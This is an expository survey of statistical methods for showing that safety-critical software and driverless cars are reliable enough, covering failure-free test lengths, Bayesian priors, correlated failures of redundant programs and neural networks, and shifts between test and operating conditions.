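Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a program is likely to keep working after it has run for t₀ hours without a failure. If its failure rate is λ, it had a probability of e^(−λt₀) of getting this far. They begin with a prior that gives equal weight to every value of λ, to represent an observer who knows nothing about the program. After the clean run, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) for a known λ, and averaging over all possible values gives

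P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the engineers would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure.

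Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. But prior knowledge would have to be very strong to make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing and then gives it a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test.

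In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message from nearly two decades earlier still held, although cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They also clarified that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. Other writers had often misread them as claiming a fixed limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

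### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

The safety record of human drivers is a less demanding target than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but it is still hard to test against. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims. They used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

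| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

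A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet that large at the time.

The 275 million miles come from the formula for a failure-free test, 3/p₀. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so a fleet that causes none is probably safer. But a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to cause 2.4 deaths, and would have about a 9% chance of causing none. The test is short because nearly every fleet that isn't far safer than human drivers will fail it.

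Estimating the death rate precisely requires observing many deaths. If the fleet causes x deaths, the standard deviation of that count is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Detecting a 20% improvement takes even longer, because the engineers have to distinguish two similar rates. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. The gap of 25 is about two and a half times the random variation of about 10 (√99), which is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance needed.

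Kalra and Paddock call even these results optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The researchers conclude that developers cannot show through test driving alone, before the cars go on sale, that driverless cars cause fewer deaths or injuries than human drivers. Crashes are common enough to compare, though this could take years.

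### What the calculations assume

The formula for a clean test multiplies probabilities, so the trials have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 test obstacles are really 300 objects, each filmed ten times in almost the same way, and the braking program always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The engineers then have only 300 independent trials, and their upper bound is 0.01 instead of 0.001. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

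The failure probability also has to stay the same during and after the test. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each counts as a million hours, the same as running one copy for a million hours. But the one-hour runs provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in the second hour, such as memory that slowly fills up.

The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in use, or the bound will apply to the wrong operational profile. The grader must also notice every failure. If it catches a random 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.001 on the rate of failures it would catch, and therefore 0.00125 on the rate of all failures. If it never recognises some kind of failure, the test puts no limit on the rate of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that as simulated tests grow longer,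 the main doubt shifts from the amount of testing to whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted.

Checking answers can also cost more than collecting them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many camera images people would have to label to show directly that a car's perception program is safe enough. It requires automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, with perception contributing at most half of the remaining risk. Under its most favourable assumptions, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images, at a cost of over €1 trillion. Germany's economic output in 2019, by comparison, was €3.5 trillion.

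### What a repair does to the evidence

Repairing a fault found in testing produces a different program, which the earlier trials did not test. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault repaired. Neither has known faults at the end, but the second probably has more undiscovered ones.

Suppose the last of the ten repairs came after 9,500 hours. Counting only the time since then leaves 500 failure-free hours, which gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.006 failures per hour. The program that never failed has a bound of 0.0003, twenty times lower.

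Most repairs presumably make a program better, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse this could make the program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Daniels and Tudor would let engineers keep the earlier data, instead of starting again from zero, if they can justify why the change doesn't invalidate it. The argument for keeping old data is even weaker for a neural network, because developers often repair one by retraining it, which can change its answers to inputs unrelated to the fault.

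Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often fix faults throughout testing and need to know when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If 20 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 sessions with a coding agent, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be 0.2%.

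Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that developers can check after every session, so they can stop testing as soon as it falls below their threshold. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound adjusted for repeated checking. Their bound excludes kinds of failure already seen, so developers still need evidence that their repairs work. The guarantee also holds only if the chance of a new kind of failure never rises during testing, and a repair that introduces a new fault could raise it.

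## Can earlier evidence or backup systems reduce the testing?

The test lengths in the previous section assume that engineers know nothing about a system except its test results. Usually they know more, such as how similar systems have performed, and can count that as evidence. They can also add a backup, so that neither system has to meet the target alone. Both approaches can shorten the testing considerably, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

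### Combining a prior with test results

Bayesian inference is the standard way to add earlier knowledge to test data. The engineers assign a prior to the unknown failure probability p. After n trials without a failure, they multiply the weight on each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that such a system would pass, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. If f(p) is the prior density, the probability that p is at most b becomes

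P(p ≤ b | n clean trials) = ∫₀ᵇ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

The earlier example of 1,000 braking designs used a simple version of this calculation, with only two possible values of p.

Choosing the prior, f(p), is the hard part. Engineers rarely have 1,000 comparable designs to count, and few could honestly state a probability for every possible value of p. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that assessors often choose a prior because it is mathematically convenient, and so add assumptions they cannot justify. Many observed failures would outweigh those assumptions, but a test with no failures may not.

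Some convenient priors barely change the number of trials required. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, requires only one trial fewer than the classical formula. But an assessor who wants to be neutral about the order of magnitude of p might pick a density proportional to p^(−0.99), which gives nearly equal weight, about 2%, to the range from 0.1 to 1, the range from 0.01 to 0.1, and so on downwards.

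Because the ranges never end, this seemingly modest prior puts most of its weight on absurdly small values of p. Under it, the probability that p is below b is b^0.01, so the assessor has assumed an 81% chance that p is below 10⁻⁹ before running any tests. After 3,000 clean trials the figure rises only to 89%, so nearly all of that confidence came from the prior. The classical formula would need about 2 billion clean trials to reach 89% confidence.

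### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less input from the assessor. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴". The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

In symbols, the assessor states that P(p ≤ ε) = θ, where ε is typically the target the developers were aiming for. The claim is that p ≤ b, where b is larger than ε. The least favourable prior makes a clean test count for as little as possible:

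- It puts all of the probability θ at ε itself. Of the systems that meet the target, these are the most likely to fail the test, so a clean result favours them least.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. These systems violate the claim by the smallest possible amount, so they are the bad systems most likely to pass.
- It puts nothing between ε and b, because systems there would satisfy the claim.

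With only two possible values of p left, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]

Suppose θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and b = 10⁻³. For 99% confidence, n is ln 11 / 0.0009005, or about 2,660 clean trials, compared with about 4,600 under the classical formula.

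| Confidence beforehand that p ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Clean trials for 95% confidence that p ≤ 10⁻³ | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,540 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,100 |
| 90% | 830 | 2,660 |
| Classical formula | 3,000 | 4,600 |

A weak prior makes the test longer than the classical one. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident in the system is assuming a 90% chance that it is bad, so more evidence is needed to outweigh that doubt.

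The saving also depends on the gap between ε and b. If the assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, the test for 99% confidence takes 4,790 trials, slightly more than the classical one. If ε is 9 × 10⁻⁴, it takes about 24,000. When ε equals b, the terms (1 − ε)ⁿ and (1 − b)ⁿ cancel, and the confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs. This is because the least favourable prior then puts p either at b or just above it, and no test can distinguish the two. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that p is lower than that.

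The least favourable prior depends on the question. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who wants a single figure for the chance that the system fails on the next demand. Even if the assessor is 99% confident that the system's probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻⁵, that figure could be about 0.01, because the remaining 1% might be the chance that the system always fails. They have seen assessors conclude from such confidence that 10⁻³ is a safe figure to use.

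Clean tests quickly rule out systems that bad. In this example, ten clean trials bring the worst case down to about 0.0004, and 1,000 bring it to about 0.000014. The prior that produces this worst case is different from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a bound. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one question to answer the other will get an overly optimistic answer.

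### The effect on driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock used the classical formula to get their figure of 275 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues recalculate it for a developer who aims to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the developer is 90% confident before road testing begins that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim, at 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the developer is only 10% confident, the claim requires 476 million miles without a death.

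The reduction in testing disappears if anyone dies during the test. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can always burst. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on that minimum rate. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence for the other 10%. Under the same assumptions, a test with one death would have to cover about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim, compared with about 435 million under the classical formula. With 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the rate is 20% below that of human drivers would take 79 billion miles, about twelve times as many as with a uniform prior.

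The method also applies to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. A developer who is certain that the new version is no worse can keep all of that evidence. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure needs another 170 million. The last figure is more than twice the old version's 69 million because the developer was 90% confident that the old version had reached the target but has no such belief about the new one.

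Driving the old version further eventually makes matters worse for the developer who is 80% confident that the new version is at least as good. A very long clean run suggests the old version is nearly perfect, but it provides no information about the 20% chance that the new version is worse, and possibly much worse.

### What could justify the prior?

Zhao and colleagues' 90% is an illustration, and a real assessor would have to defend the figure with evidence other than ordinary testing. By the classical formula, 90% confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴ requires about 23,000 clean trials, five times as many as the test that the prior was meant to shorten. For the driverless car, it requires about 21 billion miles.

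For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest using the track record of similar systems. An assessor would ask what share of the systems verified in the same way turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this is how the certification of aircraft software works in practice. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Meeting them gives regulators confidence that the software has no faults that could cause a serious failure. If the probability of this is q, and faulty software would fail on any given flight with probability r, then

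P(no failure in N flights) = q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ᴺ

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. If q is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software causes no such failure on any flight of any aircraft of that type. Under Littlewood and Strigini's uniform prior, by contrast, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 0.1% chance of running for another million without one.

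Rushby and colleagues offer this as a theory to be tested. They would ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault in that area, and count how many real systems have never failed in that way. The airliner safety record that Daniels and Tudor cite is evidence of this kind, though it covers only losses of aircraft, not lesser failures. Rushby and colleagues also accept that the public will want protection in case the software has a fault, so they would first approve an aircraft type for a limited period while it builds up a clean record.

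Neural networks have no comparable record. A network that misses one obstacle in 1,000 has faults, so its q is zero. Each new generation also differs from the last.

Zhao and colleagues advise against judging a self-driving car's safety by a falling rate of disengagements, which are occasions when a human safety driver takes over from the car. Drivers sometimes take over for no good reason and sometimes fail to notice danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A falling rate also doesn't rule out that the latest update made the car worse. Zhao and colleagues would accept a forecast from disengagement data as a prior only if the forecasting method's high-confidence predictions had usually been right.

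They are more hopeful about a simple backup safety system that uses no machine learning, can stop the car, and can be verified by conventional methods. Most of the confidence in the car's safety would then come from the backup.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Suppose two programs each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. A few thousand failure-free trials on each program could then replace the 3 million needed to test the pair directly.

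Failures are rarely independent, even when two teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x if a randomly chosen team wrote it. The average of d(x) over the operational profile is p, the failure probability of a typical program. On a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

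P(both fail) = E[d(X)²] = p² + Var(d(X))

The last step uses the fact that a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. A variance cannot be negative, so the pair fails together at least as often as it would if the failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard, and each program misses hard obstacles with probability 0.1 and never misses the rest. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the programs failed independently, both would miss an obstacle with probability p² = 10⁻⁶, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. When one program misses an obstacle, the obstacle must be hard, so the other program has a 10% chance of missing it too. The backup therefore reduces the probability of failure by a factor of ten, not the factor of a thousand that independence would give.

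Eckhardt and Lee published this model in 1985. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives a later version by Littlewood and Miller for programs built in different ways:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(d_A(X), d_B(X))

The covariance can be negative. If a camera fails mainly in glare, and a radar mainly on objects that reflect radio waves poorly, the two may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. However, Rushby points out that the covariance is hard to estimate.

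### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of them give. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities.

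The programs had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

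Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

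Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had developed the approach, and his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the classroom programmers had worked without a proper development process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study, which used stricter methods, 82 faults were removed from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This had happened repeatedly in their experiment. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group had tested 20 programs, developed by a method closely related to the UCLA one, and had also rejected independence.

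The critics also objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group of programs as failing whenever most of its members failed, even if their wrong answers differed and a vote would have exposed the disagreement. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, but the objection is stronger where disagreement can trigger a safe response. In a Swedish railway system they describe, the signals turn red if two programs disagree.

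The figures in the reply support a more moderate conclusion than either side's rhetoric. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while groups of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about 1.5. Voting made the system roughly 17 times more reliable, but anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than 25. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their programs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation between faults as debatable.

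Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes, so Knight and Leveson's question of whether versions fail independently applies to them too.

An experiment can detect joint failures of redundant programs only if they are common enough to occur during the test. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for a group of three, when the true rate is about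 10⁻⁷. So although an experiment can show that programs do not fail independently, it cannot establish that they are independent enough to meet the strictest targets.

### A backup that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their system has a complex main channel, A, and a backup, B, that is simple enough for engineers to analyse exhaustively. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation. Engineers may not be sure that B is perfect, but they can assign a probability that it is.

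The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand, even though a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Engineers can show A's failure rate at 95% confidence with about 3,000 failure-free trials, whereas showing the whole system's rate by testing would take about 300,000.

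A difficulty remains, because nobody knows either probability exactly. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* points out that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. Suppose one company built both, and the assessor thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless:

| | P(A fails) | P(B is imperfect) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
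| Careful company | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Careless company | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, but the correct average is 0.000018, almost twice as high.

At the Sizewell B reactor, a backup helped reduce the reliability required of software. The reactor had a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software's original target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant concluded that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim. At 99% confidence, the change reduced the number of failure-free tests needed from about 46,000 to 4,600. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported the 10⁻³ figure with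 high confidence.

A backup for a driverless car is harder to make perfect because it also has to detect the obstacle. Suppose the rule is to brake whenever the radar reports an object less than 30 metres ahead. Even if the code is flawless, the car could hit something the radar does not detect, so the probability of perfection has to cover the sensor and the rule as well as the code. A reactor is also usually safe once shut down, whereas a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind.

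An imperfect backup's success rate depends on which situations the learned component fails to handle. Zhao and colleagues note that this mix changes as the component evolves, so retraining the network may mean reassessing its backup.

### Redundant neural networks

Developers could instead use a second neural network as the backup. Gottschalk and colleagues, who estimated that direct testing of a car's perception program would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, asked how far this would reduce the number. If two networks each fail with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

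P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If the correlation ρ is zero, about 52 million images are enough under the same favourable assumptions. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the number to 37 billion. The example with hard obstacles had a correlation of about 0.1.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71, and giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58. On small photographs, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same images and 0.65 with separate ones.

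Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising networks for making the same mistakes. A heavy enough penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Showing each network a different view of the same object helped more. With three-dimensional digits seen from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.25. If two networks had that correlation and each failed with probability 0.001, they would fail together with probability 0.00025, which is only four times lower than for one network alone. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these are toy problems and that the results do not carry over directly to sensors as different as cameras and radar.

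Developers with a better pair of sensors would still have to show that the correlation ρ is low. To benefit fully from redundancy, they need ρ to be about as small as p. If p is 0.001, showing this would take roughly 3 million labelled examples according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, about as many as testing the pair directly to 10⁻⁶.

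## What if the conditions of use differ from the conditions of the test?

The test lengths calculated so far assume that situations arise in the test in the same proportions as in use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) points out that this is IEC 61508's first assumption for statistical testing. Conformal prediction, a way of attaching guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs, normally needs a similar assumption. When the assumption is false, a correct calculation can lead to a wrong conclusion. In the grey mattress example, the braking program was forty times worse in the city than in the region where the company tested it. Engineers can limit the error only if they know something about how the conditions of use differ from those of the test.

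### Two bounds on the increase

Let P(i) be the probability of situation i in the test, Q(i) its probability in use, and f(i) the chance that the program fails on it. Then

p_use − p_test = Σ [Q(i) − P(i)] × f(i)

In the worst case, the program fails on every situation that is more common in use and on no others. The sum then equals the total of Q(i) − P(i) over those situations. Statisticians call this total the total variation distance, D. It is the share of probability that would have to move between situations to turn one profile into the other. Therefore

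p_use ≤ p_test + D

Suppose p_test is 10⁻⁶ and D is 0.001. The bound on the failure probability in use is then 0.001001, about a thousand times p_test, because one situation in 1,000 might be of a kind that the test lacked, and the program might fail on all of them. It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, but 3,000 such trials drawn from the conditions of use would have supported a bound of about 0.001.

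To keep the bound near 10⁻⁶, the engineers would need to show that D is also about 10⁻⁶. Even showing that a single, named kind of situation arises in fewer than about one in a million uses would take about 3 million observations of real use. They also could not measure D by comparing two collections of photographs, because hardly any photograph appears in both.

The other bound uses ratios. If no situation is more than w times as likely in use as in the test, then Q(i) ≤ w × P(i), and

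p_use = Σ Q(i) f(i) ≤ w × Σ P(i) f(i) = w × p_test

With w = 3, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in the test rises to at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ in use. This bound is much tighter than the first when failures are rare, but w is infinite if use includes even one situation that the test could never have produced. An attacker who chooses inputs that cause failures can also make w enormous.

The engineers can combine the two ideas by setting aside the situations that are more than w times as likely in use as in the test. If these make up a share s of use, then p_use ≤ w × p_test + s. Suppose 99.99% of what the car meets in use is at most three times as likely as in the test. The bound is then 3 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000103, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining 0.01%.

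We can't tighten either bound without knowing where the program fails. Both bounds are exact in the mattress example if the other obstacles keep their relative proportions: 0.0005 + 0.0195 = 0.02, and 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02.

### Testing each type of situation separately

In stratified testing, engineers sort situations into types, measure the failure rate for each type, and weight the results by how often each type occurs in use. If the mix changes, they can change the weights without repeating the tests. Here is an invented example for the braking program:

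| Type of obstacle | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Share in the region | Share in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 80% | 60% |
| Fallen branch | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 15% | 5% |
| Household goods | 10,000 | 40 | 0.004 | 5% | 35% |

The estimated failure probability is 0.00043 in the region and 0.0015 in the city. If the company had drawn its 30,000 obstacles in the region's proportions, only 1,500 would have been household goods, and it would have expected about six misses among them. Six misses would be a poor basis for estimating the miss rate of a type that accounts for over 90% of the misses in the city.

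Vaicenavicius and colleagues separate how often obstacles appear from how often the program misses them, which allows a simpler version of this. If a new region has twice as many obstacles but the same mix, only the first factor changes. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, has adopted the method in an annex, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

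Reweighting works only if the miss rate for each type is the same in both places. If household goods are mostly cardboard boxes in the region and mattresses in the city, 0.004 is the wrong figure for the city. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that weighting cannot remove bias within a group, so the engineers should choose groups within which the system performs almost uniformly. They also need a reliable count of how often each type occurs in use.

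### A bound for a clean test with the wrong profile

If no failures occur during the test, every estimated miss rate is zero, and so is their weighted average under any profile. Bishop and Povyakalo derive an upper bound for this case. Their intended application is nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several types of plant incident.

Suppose the system passes nᵢ tests of type i, and its unknown failure probability on that type is qᵢ. Its chance of passing every test is at most e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At 95% confidence, the engineers must consider every set of values for which this is at least 0.05, so Σ nᵢqᵢ can be as high as ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. The failure probability in use is Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of type i in use. To make this as large as possible, they assign all the failures to the type with the most use per test:

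upper bound = 3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 clean tests of five types:

| Type | Tests | Share of tests | Share in use, if type 3 is more common than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

If use matches the test, the bound is the usual 0.001. If type 3 makes up 10.2% of use instead of 0.2%, the formula gives 0.051, which is 51 times higher. This is the w-fold bound applied to types, since 51 is the largest ratio of a type's share in use to its share in the test. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because six clean tests cannot rule out a system that fails on 39% of type 3 demands.

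Relatively few extra tests can offset much of the effect of a difference between test and use. Adding 300 tests of type 3 reduces the worst case to about 0.0023, even if another type is ten percentage points more common than expected. Adding 300 tests of every type keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever type grows by that much. Engineers who know nothing about the profile would need about 3,000 clean tests of each type, or 15,000 in all, because any one type might account for all use.

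Rare types of incident need fewer extra tests. Suppose a test of 4,600 demands covers 50 very rare types. Including at least five demands of each type adds at most 250 demands, and the original bound stays valid as long as no type makes up more than about 0.1% of demands in use. But the demands tested within each type must still be representative, and the list of types must be complete.

### Situations nobody has seen

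Engineers can't list every situation that occurs on a road, but they can estimate how much their list leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, used earlier for new kinds of failure, also works for new kinds of situation. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the estimate to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

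Any one of the n observations, had it come last, would have been of a new type only if its type appeared nowhere else in the data. The share of observations whose type appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 obstacles, and 50 types appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next obstacle is of an unseen type is 50/100,000, or 0.0005. Suppose the program fails on every unseen type, as Kläs and colleagues assumed for stop signs outside the intended conditions. With s as the unseen share, this gives

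p_use ≤ (1 − s) × p_seen + s

Even if the program fails on only one in a million obstacles of the types already seen, the result is about 0.0005. Further testing on those types would make almost no difference.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find errors. It treats each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. If no error has appeared, the first error would be a new species, so the estimated chance of a new species is also a ceiling on the chance of an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes. However, this ceiling applies only to the tool's inputs, which may be very different from those of real users.

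The ceiling is also an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. It would be zero if every type in the fleet's records appeared at least twice, but a type that makes up one obstacle in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 observations.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers define a type. It is 100% if they treat every photograph as its own type. With only two types, "vehicle" and "other", it will soon be zero, but each type will contain very different situations.

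*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off. They train a neural network to sort motorway scenes into a chosen number of categories, then calculate how many scenes a dataset needs for every category to appear at least once. They also include a hypothetical undiscovered category with a chosen frequency. Developers need about 30,000 independent scenes for a 95% chance of seeing one category that makes up a ten-thousandth of traffic, and about 69,000 for the same chance of seeing all of 50 such categories.

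### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as when the camera software isn't good enough for some situation on the road. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) is low enough.

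The standard calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, gives the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car behind does not recognise the ice as a load that could fall, so it does not keep a greater distance. If the developers had never thought of ice on trucks, this scenario would be in area 3.

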